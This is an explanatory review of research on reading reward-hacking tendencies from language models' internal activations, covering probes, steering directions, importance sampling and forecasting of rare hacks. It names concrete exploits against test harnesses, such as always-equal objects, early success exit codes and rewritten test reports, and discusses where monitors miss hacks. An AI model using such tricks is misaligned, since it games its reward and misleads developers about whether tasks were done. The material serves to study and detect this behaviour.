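# Reading reward-hacking tendencies from a language model's activations before they show in its outputs

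## What does it mean to read a reward-hacking tendency from inside a model?

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how the work is scored, without doing the intended task. Language models that write code sometimes do this, and researchers usually catch it by reading the code. Since 2025, several groups have also looked for it in the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. They aim partly to identify a model that is inclined to cheat even when none of its sampled outputs shows cheating.

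When a model writes Python programs for competition problems, a test suite can run each program and check its answers. The model can pass the tests by solving the problem, or by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison succeeds. It can also end the program with the exit code for success before the tests check anything, or add a configuration file that rewrites the test report to "passed". *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training environments deliberately left open to these three tricks, and *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) uses environments that allow the same three.

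Suppose someone samples a thousand solutions from the model and finds no cheating in any of them. The model may have no tendency to cheat. But it may cheat once in several thousand attempts, or only on problems harder than those in the sample, or it may be a few dozen training steps away from cheating on most problems. The thousand solutions would look the same in all of these cases, but the activations might differ.

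### How a rare trick becomes common

Tricks like these work during reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a scoring program gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The developers' intentions affect this process only through the score. One complete attempt, including the model's reasoning and actions, is called a rollout, and a copy of the model saved at one point in training is called a checkpoint.

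Beigi and colleagues trained a coding model on a proxy reward, the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite. They held out a gold reward, the share passed in a complete suite, to represent the intended task. They counted a rollout as a hack when it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and under 0.1 on the gold reward. The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the time the gold rate reached 0.12, roughly 65% of attempts were hacks. Hack onset, the point where the hacking rate passes a set threshold (25% in this study) and stays above it, came at about step 164.

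Training can make a very rare behaviour common. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a test in which a small model wrote stories about an ancient forest and got extra reward for using an arbitrary word that the prompt never mentioned. "Tuesday" initially appeared in 0.16% of stories, so about one in five batches of a thousand stories would not contain it. After 100 training steps, it appeared in 47.7%. "Forgotten" started at 7.8% and took 11 steps to pass 50%.

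Training can only amplify what the model already produces occasionally, and an algorithm that compares attempts cannot improve the model when they all get the same score. Learning the intended task can also slow the amplification. In a related set-up, a planted word reached half of its possible reward after 38 steps when the stated task was nearly impossible, and after 77 steps when the model could get better at the task gradually. Prime Intellect concludes that no starting rate is low enough to be safe. Six words in one small model are weak evidence for such a general rule, and a model is less likely to produce a working exploit by chance than a single word. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model's current hack rate predicts its later one.

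### What researchers read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at every layer. Most work on reward hacking uses activations from the residual stream, which carries information from one layer to the next. The model computes activations anyway, so reading them takes little extra computation.

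A direction is a vector in the same space as the activations that is meant to represent a concept. Researchers usually compute it by averaging the activations over texts that have some property and subtracting the average over texts that lack it. They then score a new activation by how far it extends along that direction. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in an activation, then uses the weighted sum as a score to predict the label. Either method picks up whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be the property the researcher had in mind.

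Researchers can also change the activations. In steering, they add or subtract a direction while the model generates text and see whether its behaviour changes. In ablation, they remove the part of the activation that lies along the direction. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, use a milder method called capping, which changes an activation only when its score passes a threshold, and then only enough to bring the score back to that threshold. If subtracting a direction makes a model cheat less, and subtracting random directions of the same size does not, that is evidence that the direction plays some part in the cheating. A probe's accuracy can't show this, because the probe may be detecting a by-product of the cheating.

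The usual measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a value below 0.5 means that positive cases tend to score lower than negative ones. When hacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the AUROC is high. The AUROC also depends on which negative cases are used. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares attempts only with other attempts at the same problem, so that a probe can't improve its AUROC by recognising which problems invite cheating.

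### Three claims that run together

A sentence such as "the activations reveal reward hacking" can mean any of these:

- *A present hack*: this rollout contains a hack now.
- *An imminent hack*: this rollout contains no hack yet but soon will.
- *A latent tendency*: this checkpoint will hack in other situations, or after more training, though its samples look clean.

To support a claim about present hacks, a researcher needs labelled rollouts and a reading that ranks the hacked ones above the honest ones. The labels are fairly easy to get by running the gold tests, but they need to be defined with care. Jiang and colleagues gave each of 173,561 coding rollouts two labels, one for whether the model attempted a shortcut and one for whether the shortcut also fooled the visible tests while the hidden tests failed. Monitors trained on successful exploits were good at finding successful exploits.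 But on problems where the model could edit the tests, they ranked attempted shortcuts with AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.65, in some cases far worse than chance. Monitors trained on attempts scored 0.96 or higher. Attempts matter here because a failed one, though it earns no reward, is as good a sign of the model's inclination as a successful one.

Readings used to predict an imminent hack have to come from before the first hacking action and be compared with readings from runs that got equally far without hacking. Jiang and colleagues ran their monitor when the model had written between 10% and 90% of its final turn, but they point out that this does not measure how long before the shortcut the monitor can detect it. At the 50% mark, the model may already have written the line that cheats. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) aligns the runs correctly for one benchmark,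 using the first edit to a test file as the reference point and examining the turns before it.

Detecting a latent tendency requires still more evidence. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, asks whether one can detect a rising propensity to hack before observing any hack. To show this, a researcher must take a reading from a checkpoint that shows little or no hacking, measure how often the model hacks later or in other settings, and show that the reading predicts this better than the current hack rate does. Beigi and colleagues report a similar kind of result. Among checkpoints that hacked in under 5% of attempts, those with a high score for understanding the exploits hacked in 37% of attempts 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score. The score came from the model's answers to questions, which other models graded, so the result shows that checkpoints with little current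 hacking can differ in how much they hack later. Showing that activations also predict this difference would require separate evidence.

Only this last claim concerns a tendency in the full sense, meaning how likely a model is to hack unprompted over a stated range of situations. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours, as distinct from capabilities, and objects that a single summary score depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark. For example, a model that hacks in half of all impossible tasks and never in solvable ones would have a hack rate of 50% on a benchmark of impossible tasks, but 5% on one where a tenth of the tasks are impossible.

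A single rollout also can't establish that a model has a tendency to reward hack. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make a similar point in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, arguing that calling a behaviour strategic deception requires reasoning about what the system would have done in other scenarios. Their example is a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. It may be misleading its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door, and one has to vary the owner's reaction to find out. Reward hacking is easier in one respect, because the tests can show that a hack happened without any judgement about motive, but establishing a tendency still requires reasoning about what the model would do in other scenarios.

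How a model will behave after more training depends on the training as well as on the model. Beigi and colleagues studied a checkpoint that hacked in 40% of attempts. Under the original proxy reward, its hack rate was rising toward a ceiling near 65%. When they continued training from the same checkpoint with the gold reward, the rate fell to 3%. Anyone making a forecast from activations therefore has to state which reward they assume.

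These claims are easily confused, as in Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao's *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026). They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking, and trained a classifier to tell the versions' activations apart. They then interpreted its output for each token as the probability of reward hacking during generation. But the classifier's training labels recorded which version produced a token, not whether the token was part of a hack. A high score early in a response could therefore reflect a lasting difference between the two versions, an upcoming hack, or just the different styles of the two training sets. On further versions that the classifier had never seen, scores rose with the share of hacking examples in the training data, which best fits a lasting difference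 between versions. However, all those versions had also trained on hacks, so style could still explain the rise.

### Four things a reading might track

A reading that is high where hacks occur might reflect knowledge of an exploit, the topic of cheating, a temporary state during the run, or a lasting inclination to hack. Only the last is the tendency itself, and the others often occur with it.

A model can recognize reward hacks before reinforcement learning and still understand them after it has mostly stopped using them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter coding model took a multiple-choice quiz before any reinforcement learning and identified exit-code tricks, always-equal objects and test configuration files as reward hacks. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the gold reward reduced hacking to 3%, but the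 score for understanding the exploits stayed near 0.73, about where it had been. A probe that tracks such knowledge would have kept flagging a model that had almost stopped hacking. Those warnings might have been justified, because hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps once the flawed proxy reward came back, compared with 164 steps the first time.

Passages that only discuss cheating can be mislabelled as hacking. A model may write in its chain of thought (the reasoning text before or between its actions) that it could hard-code the expected answers, and then decide against it. Meek and colleagues found that an automatic judge had labelled some passages of this kind as hacking, and ran a second round of judging to keep only passages in which the model commits to the hack. They also built one direction from hacking passages and another from passages in which the model declines to hack. The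 two had a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Both kinds of passage tend to come at a decision point, shortly before the model acts, so part of the apparent hacking direction may just mark that a decision is near.

Repeated failure is the clearest case of a passing state. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built a direction from short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, such as tuning a piano or restoring a chair, none of which involved hacking. In one of their models, the score on this direction rose over the turns before a hack and dropped once the model had tampered with the tests. The size of the rise separated cheating runs from the others with an AUROC of 0.77. But 73% of the runs that never cheated also reached, at some point, the score at which cheating runs hacked. The score tracks how the task is going, so it is useful for judging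 risk within a run, but it doesn't show whether this model is more inclined to cheat than another model facing the same difficulty.

Identifying a standing tendency requires comparing different models in the same situation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a preliminary comparison of this kind, in which one internal feature was more active in versions of GPT-4o trained on reward-hacking transcripts than in baseline versions. Because the comparison is between whole models, an isolated lapse in one run is unlikely to explain the difference. However, these models had learned to hack from examples, so the finding does not cover models whose sampled outputs show no sign of hacking.

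A model that has only begun to hack may also not have an inclination to cheat. EleutherAI fine-tuned a model on exploits and searched the reasoning before its successful ones for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared in 62.5% of cases at an early checkpoint, compared with 16.7% at a later one, where hacking was far more common. The early exploits looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had happened to produce code that fooled the checker. The activations might hold something that the written reasoning leaves out. If they don't, a probe for the inclination to cheat would detect nothing at this early stage, when a warning would be most useful.

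## How much reward hacking can sampling miss?

The obvious alternative to reading activations is to run the model many times and count the hacks. This measures the behaviour directly and requires no access to the model's internals, but it works badly when hacks are rare.

### What a clean test rules out

If a model hacks with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no hacks in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n. At this confidence level, 1,000 samples without a hack are compatible with a hack rate of up to about 1 in 333, and 10,000 with a rate of up to about 1 in 3,333.

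Suppose a model reward hacks in 1 of every 100,000 samples. A test of 10,000 samples would contain 0.1 hacks on average and would have about a 90% chance of containing none. A reinforcement learning run of 500 steps with 1,000 rollouts each draws 500,000 samples. At a constant rate, the run would contain about five hacks on average, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. Each hack would earn a high reward, so training might well raise the rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 samples without a hack, more than half as many as the training run draws.

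Clean results are still some evidence of a lower failure rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean test should shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, 520 clean prompts shift the odds toward the lower one by a factor of almost 14. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the factor is 1.3. By the same formula, 10,000 clean samples from the model above shift the odds by a factor of only 1.05.

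The 3/n bound also applies only to the kind of attempt the researcher sampled. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had one model reword harmful requests, without any trickery, and estimated how often other models would answer each version harmfully. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings. Hacking on coding tasks may be less sensitive to wording, but finding no hacking on one set of problems is weak evidence about a different set.

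A small sample can miss harmful answers that a larger one would find. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B received 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it generated 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Some of that increase may come from errors by the automatic judge. Even if every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flags 1 answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests. The same problem affects counts of very rare reward hacks, because the checker's error rate has to be lower than the hack rate.

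### Making hacks common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare event happens without waiting for it to occur naturally. Suppose a model begins its reasoning with "The checker only looks at the exit code" once in a million attempts, and hacks half the time when it does. Seeing one such hack takes about two million attempts. If a researcher writes the sentence into the model's chain of thought and lets the model continue, a hundred attempts give about fifty hacks. Multiplying this 50% hack rate by the one-in-a-million chance of the opening gives the rate at which the model would begin this way and hack on its own, 1 in 2 million.

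In general, the researcher draws many openings from another source, called the proposal. Each resulting hack gets the weight p/q, where p is the probability of the opening under the tested model and q is its probability under the proposal. Attempts without a hack count as zero. The average over all attempts is an unbiased estimate of the model's own hack rate, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions, as long as the proposal can produce every opening that the model can. But if most of the model's hacks follow openings that the proposal rarely produces, nearly every estimate will be too low, and a rare one will be far too high.

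Angell and colleagues build the proposal by adding a harmfulness direction to the model's activations, which produces an unsafe copy. To keep the weights moderate, they blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original after the first tokens. Their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, they tested single answers from models that do not reason first. A coding rollout can run to thousands of tokens, and every token to which the two models assign different probabilities makes the weights more uneven.

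Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a similar direction to search for harmful continuations, then add up the probabilities that the original model gives them. The sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a proven lower bound even if the direction is a poor one. When a test finds no harmful answers, ordinary statistics give a lower bound of zero. The method would be harder to use for reward hacking. Nazeri and colleagues count an answer as harmful from its first harmful phrase, whatever follows, so one short phrase can account for a lot of probability. But whether a program is a hack usually depends on the whole program, and any particular program is extremely improbable.

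Estimating the probability of a rare event doesn't strictly require a proposal distribution. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but periodically shift their sampling budget toward partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. In principle, a probe could rank these partial answers.

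### EleutherAI's test on coding exploits

EleutherAI applied importance sampling to reward hacking. The group generated about 1,200 coding problems covering 26 types of exploit. Each problem had a checker with one flaw, and the problem text included a hint with enough information to exploit it. One checker treated the text "ERROR_CODE_42" as a passed test, and another skipped all the tests if the code contained a certain comment. A solution counted as an exploit if it passed the flawed checker but failed a second, secure one.

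The researchers dropped two exploit types and split the others into 14 for training and 10 for testing. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, on examples of the 14 training types and saved checkpoints along the way. By the last checkpoint, the model exploited the flaw in 61% of its attempts at the test problems, although it had not trained on those exploit types.

They then needed openings that lead to exploits but still read like the model's own reasoning. Their technique, reasoning interpolation, uses a second copy of GPT-OSS-20B as a donor. They fine-tuned the donor on test problems followed by exploits, with no reasoning in between. When they let the donor reason again, it still produced working exploits in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning usually made the plan clear. They gave the first words of that reasoning to the checkpoint they were testing and let it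 finish. Because they had not trained the donor's reasoning directly, they hoped the text would still be natural for the original model.

The donor's openings were comparatively probable. At the first checkpoint, a typical five-word opening from the donor had a probability of roughly one in seven million, and 4.1% of attempts that started with one ended in an exploit. Five-word openings by Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to write reasoning that leads to the exploit, had a typical probability of about one in three trillion and an exploit rate of 0.5%. Openings from Qwen 3 8B, a donor from another model family, led to exploits almost as often as GPT-OSS-20B's own but were far less probable than either of the other two sets.

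Even so, the estimates were poor while exploits were rare:

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Observed exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates are two to five orders of magnitude too low. They also fall a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15, while the observed rate rises. Each of these early estimates typically depended on only one to ten successful exploits, so a single unusual weight could change the result completely. The late estimates above 1 can't be valid probabilities and probably reflect the same instability.

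For four of the more complicated exploit types, plain sampling found nothing before checkpoint 25. With 64 attempts at each of the 62 problems for these types, finding no exploits would still be consistent with an average rate of up to about 1 in 1,300. Importance sampling estimated the rate at about 1 in 13,500 at checkpoint 6, which is below that limit, but these data can't show whether the estimate was right.

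The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. For each exploit type, EleutherAI fitted a line through the estimates from the first checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would pass 10% at any point in training. The AUROC was 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00 with three. Openings from the Qwen donor gave 0.63 and 0.82, and Claude's gave 0.27 and 0.52. EleutherAI also measured the probability the model assigned to ready-made exploits with no reasoning before them, but this was no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.45.

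The perfect AUROC is weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from only 16 cases, six in which the exploit rate passed 10% and ten in which it did not. Only two of those ten came from the model trained on exploits, and the other eight came from control training on unrelated data. The AUROC compares each positive case with each negative one, and in 48 of the 60 pairs the predictor only had to distinguish a model that was learning exploits from one that was not. EleutherAI acknowledges that this is much easier than predicting whether a particular reinforcement learning run will lead to hacking, and that two negatives from the exploit-trained model are too few to support a confident conclusion. The published comparison also omits the simplest predictor, the trend in observed exploits, so it doesn't show that importance sampling does better than counting exploits.

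Another limitation is that the donor was trained on the same exploits the researchers wanted to predict. In a real run, a model may find exploits nobody has thought of, and a monitor would have to generalise to them from known ones.

The group also trained the model to imitate examples of exploits, through supervised fine-tuning, instead of using reinforcement learning. They did this partly for technical reasons and partly because it allowed more experiments and gave more predictable learning curves. EleutherAI's companion post, *Investigating reward hacking*, reports that no reinforcement learning run the researchers could feasibly study produced high rates of hacking. Many of the apparent hacks in those runs were genuine but buggy attempts that passed weak tests. The training method could matter a great deal for prediction, because imitation pushes the model toward exploits from the first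 step, while reinforcement learning does so only once the model happens to produce a hack. Early checkpoints from reinforcement learning may therefore show no trend.

### Exploits that nobody seems to have planned

The early estimates failed because the donor's openings put the idea of exploiting the checker at the start of the reasoning, and most of the model's own early exploits didn't begin that way. This problem affects other methods too. Three of the four successful exploits at checkpoint 6, and most of the 56 at checkpoint 15, contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" anywhere in the reasoning. Where such a word did appear, it tended to come late. The median position of the first one was 74% of the way through the reasoning at checkpoint 15 and still 41% at checkpoint 44.

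Combining these shares with the observed exploit rates suggests that, between checkpoints 15 and 44, exploits without such words rose about fourfold, from 0.3% to 1.1% of attempts, while exploits with them rose about thirtyfold, from 0.2% to 5.5%. This assumes that the exploits whose reasoning the researchers searched are typical of all exploits at those checkpoints. If so, a method that looks for deliberate intent would miss most of the early exploits but could detect the kind that later becomes most common. That would also explain why EleutherAI found the slope predictive even though its estimate of the level was far off, which is close to the group's own interpretation.

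In reinforcement learning, a program that passes the checker without solving the problem gets the same reward whether the exploit was accidental or deliberate, so training can start by reinforcing accidental exploits. A direction built from passages in which a model decides to cheat would correctly give accidental exploits a low score. To detect them, a researcher would need to look for a different signal, such as an internal representation that the code doesn't solve the problem, and would need different labelled examples to find it.

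The early exploits may not all have been accidents, since a word search would miss a model that reasons "the validator accepts this string, so return it". Some of the hints were bogus clarifications about how the grading worked, and a model could follow these believing they were part of the task. Such innocent exploits would be less common on problems without hints.

### Forecasting and searching from outputs

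In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a model's outputs to predict rare behaviour over many more queries than anyone has tested, without estimating a tiny probability for each case. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a response shows the behaviour. They convert each probability p into the score −log(−log p) and keep the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit that line and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

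They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. But the forecasts depend on just ten data points and hold only if the later queries resemble the test queries.

For coding tasks, the same approach might estimate how likely a model is to hack on the most tempting problem in a large training set. However, the elicitation probabilities are hard to measure. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. A hack can take too many forms for one text to represent it, and EleutherAI's near-chance result with ready-made exploits suggests that this shortcut fails for hacking. Repeated sampling would work,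 but it would require the many samples that the forecast was meant to avoid. The forecast also covers only further queries to the same model, not its behavior after more training.

Another approach is to search for situations that bring out a behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains a reinforcement learning agent to write realistic prompts that make a model behave in a specified way. This gives what Transluce calls a propensity bound. Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes it as a lower bound on how often and how much the responses fit a description in ordinary language. A lower bound complements the 3/n rule because it can establish that a tendency exists, but a low value may only mean that the search failed. EleutherAI suggests starting such a search from reasoning interpolation, since the donor's openings are already fairly natural and often lead to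 exploits.

Searches also find flaws in the scoring method. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), later work from Transluce, describes an automatic judge that initially counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm. The researchers had people review the transcripts and revised the judge's instructions until its judgments agreed with the reviewers'. They then estimated how often each behaviour occurs by resampling responses to the prompts they had found. These rates apply only to those prompts and don't measure how often a model will meet similar ones in use or in training.

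Goodfire, an interpretability company, has preliminary results on a method that exaggerates the effect of training. It compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after post-training and amplifies the difference, so that behaviour which training made slightly more likely becomes common enough to notice. Applying it to two checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run might reveal a hack that is becoming more common, but it would not measure the hack's actual rate.

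### What an activation reading has to beat

A reading of a latent tendency has to predict later hacking better than the current hack rate does. A fair test would compare similar training runs, only some of which later led to hacking. With the same compute, the reading should also predict later hacking better than both the trend in importance-sampling estimates and the model's answers to direct questions about exploits.

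An activation reading wouldn't have to be very accurate to be valuable. Kaur extends her calculation to any testing procedure, and the strength of the evidence depends on how differently the procedure turns out for safe and unsafe models. Suppose a reading is high for 90% of checkpoints that will go on to hack and for 10% of those that won't. One low reading then multiplies the odds that a checkpoint is safe by nine. The same shift takes about 4,400 clean samples when distinguishing a hack rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate, and about 440,000 when distinguishing 1 in 100,000 from half that. But if the reading is high for 90% of both groups, a low reading is not evidence of safety, even if the same probe ranks individual rollouts perfectly.

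Measuring those two percentages takes many training runs, because each run gives only one outcome, no matter how many rollouts are sampled from it. Even with twenty runs that led to hacking, the 90% figure would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

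## How is a reward-hacking direction built and read?

A direction picks up whatever separates the two sets of examples used to build it, so the sets should differ in reward hacking and, ideally, in nothing else.

### Choosing the examples

The most direct contrast is between hacking rollouts and ordinary ones. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) builds its direction this way. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained some of their probes on hacking and non-hacking responses to the same kind of task. Such examples are close to what a monitor will process in use. But hacking rollouts may also come from harder problems than ordinary ones, or mention tests more often. Wong and colleagues took their responses from the original model and from three training runs that had ended in hacking.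 Most of the hacks presumably came from the trained models, so a probe could score well partly by detecting those models' writing style.

Meek and colleagues contrast hacks with explicit refusals to hack. They used 103 rollouts on coding tasks whose corrupted tests no honest solution can pass. A judge model labelled sentence-length segments in which the tested model hacked or declined to hack. Both kinds of segment raise the possibility of cheating, so the topic alone can't separate them. The direction may instead pick up the act of declining. The judge looked for declines in which the model chose to submit its failing solution, so declines are more closely tied to finishing the task than hacks are, and the direction may pick that up too. It could also reflect refusal in general. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that directions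 for traits such as openness and sycophancy partly overlap, positively or negatively, with a model's direction for refusing harmful requests.

Wu and Tang (2026) wrote 80 pairs of general sentences about shortcuts for *From Rebound to Remedy*, avoiding the vocabulary of programming. In one pair, a metric rewards closing support tickets. One speaker decides to close them without fixing anything, and the other decides to fix the underlying problem. In all three pairs printed in the paper, the shortcut sentence contains "so I can" and mentions scoring well, while its partner contains "so I should". If the other 77 pairs are similar, the direction partly separates talk of scores from talk of duty. It also represents exploitation that the speaker states openly, and many early exploits may not include such a statement.

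Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues avoided examples of cheating by using their stories about tasks going well or badly. Three models wrote the stories, on 50 topics, and were told never to state how the task was going or use emotional words. They also wrote control stories about hard tasks that were progressing and about stalled tasks with low stakes. A direction built from these stories can't depend on the vocabulary of exploits, but it represents a condition that may lead to hacking rather than hacking itself. It also picked up mood despite the ban on emotional words, with about a third of its squared length lying in the space spanned by 53 emotion directions.

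A researcher can also keep the task the same and change the grader named in the prompt, for example from an automatic test script to a human expert. Closely matched pairs are easy to produce this way. However, the model has not yet acted when it reads the prompt, so the difference in activations reflects what the prompt says about the grader, including its exact wording. An honest model also needs to represent who will check its work. Wu and Tang built a related direction from sentences in which a speaker believes that someone is testing them, and it tracked hacking less closely than their shortcut direction did.

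A direction also depends on the number and format of the examples used to build it. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built directions for 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter chat model. With 5 to 30 examples, the direction varied widely from one random sample to the next. With 200 to 500, directions from different samples had cosine similarities above 0.99. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses 250 examples, a number chosen after similar tests. The reward-hacking studies use little data by this standard. Wu and Tang computed each direction from 60 pairs, and Meek and colleagues computed their hacking average from 19 rollouts, although each rollout can contribute many segments. Format also matters. When Braun and colleagues presented the same examples in different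 prompt formats, the resulting directions had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so a direction can be almost identical across samples and still depend heavily on the format.

### Choosing a layer and a token

The researcher runs the examples through the model and stores the residual-stream activations at chosen layers and tokens. The right layer for steering is rarely known in advance (*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, 2026). Researchers usually build a direction at several layers and keep the one that best separates examples set aside for this choice. Meek and colleagues tried every fourth layer and chose layer 35. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues chose layers 51, 16 and 40 in their three models, but accuracy was high across the middle and later layers, so the exact choice may matter little for reading.

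*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* offers a way to choose a layer with less computation. At each layer, it compares the activation differences for individual pairs of examples to see whether they point the same way. Layers with high agreement at the end of the prompt were more likely to give effective steering. Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern across behaviours. Steering worked better when the individual differences agreed with their average, which was a poor summary of the behaviour when they scattered.

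An activation depends only on the text up to its token, so the token position determines what information a reading can contain. Beigi and colleagues show every checkpoint the same problems and candidate solutions, ask it to assess them, and read the activation at the last token of the question, before the model answers. Because the text is the same each time, a change in the score must come from the model and not from differences in the exploits it writes. However, the reading reflects how a model assesses a given solution, which may differ from what it would write itself.

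Other studies read the direction while the model works. In Qwen and Gemma, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues average the reading over each of the model's turns. In GPT-OSS-20B, their direction passed validation only at the boundary between turns, so they read it at the start of each turn. Wu and Tang read the last token of each example sentence. For the scores they use in training, they say they read the last token of the prompt, but this is probably a mistake, because all attempts at a problem share the same prompt and would give the same reading.

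### Computing the direction

Let P be the set of activations from the examples with the property and N the set from the examples without it. The difference in means is

v = (1/|P|) Σ h − (1/|N|) Σ h

where the first sum runs over the activations h in P and the second over those in N. The score of a new activation h is its normalized projection,

s(h) = (v · h) / ‖v‖

Here v · h is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Because we divide by ‖v‖, doubling v doesn't change the scores. The scores still depend on the length of h, which can vary between layers and models, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues report theirs as a percentage of the length of the residual-stream activation.

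Suppose that activations contain only two numbers, and that the average is (3, 2) for hacks, (1, 2) for refusals to hack and (0, 0) for ordinary work. The first number can be thought of as commitment to a hack and the second as thinking about cheating. Suppose also that there are two new activations. One is a refusal at (0, 3), where the model thinks a lot about cheating but isn't going to do it. The other is a hack at (2, 0), where the model cheats without dwelling on it.

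The hack-minus-ordinary direction is (3, 2), with length √13 ≈ 3.61. The refusal scores (3 × 0 + 2 × 3)/√13 ≈ 1.66, and the quiet hack scores (3 × 2 + 2 × 0)/√13 ≈ 1.66, so no threshold can separate them. A threshold halfway between the average scores for hacks and ordinary work, about 1.80, would miss the quiet hack and flag the average refusal, which scores 1.94.

The hack-minus-refusal direction is (3, 2) − (1, 2) = (2, 0), with length 2. The refusal scores 0 on it and the quiet hack scores 2. This is better here, but the direction was built without examples of ordinary work. So if some ordinary activity, such as confidently editing a file, also raised the first number, it would score like a hack.

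Meek and colleagues use a variant that includes ordinary work. Within each rollout, they subtract the average of the other segments from the average of the hacking segments, which removes much of what is specific to the problem. They average these differences over rollouts, then repeat the procedure for refusals. They scale both results to length 1 and subtract the refusal direction from the hacking direction. In the two-number example, the resulting direction is about (0.75, −0.66). The quiet hack scores 1.50, ordinary work scores 0 and the refusal scores −1.99, so a refusal now counts as evidence against hacking.

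Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also find the main directions along which activations vary in neutral dialogues, enough to account for half of the variance, and remove these from their reward-hacking direction. This is meant to remove the effects of grammar and subject matter unrelated to how a task is going. It barely changed how well the direction classified stories that weren't used to build it.

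### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A logistic probe learns its weights instead of taking them from averages. It converts an activation into a probability,

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

where w holds one weight for each number in the activation and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [y ln p(h) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p(h))]

where y is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise. The loss is large when the probe is confident and wrong. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, because an activation has thousands of numbers and there may be only a few hundred examples.

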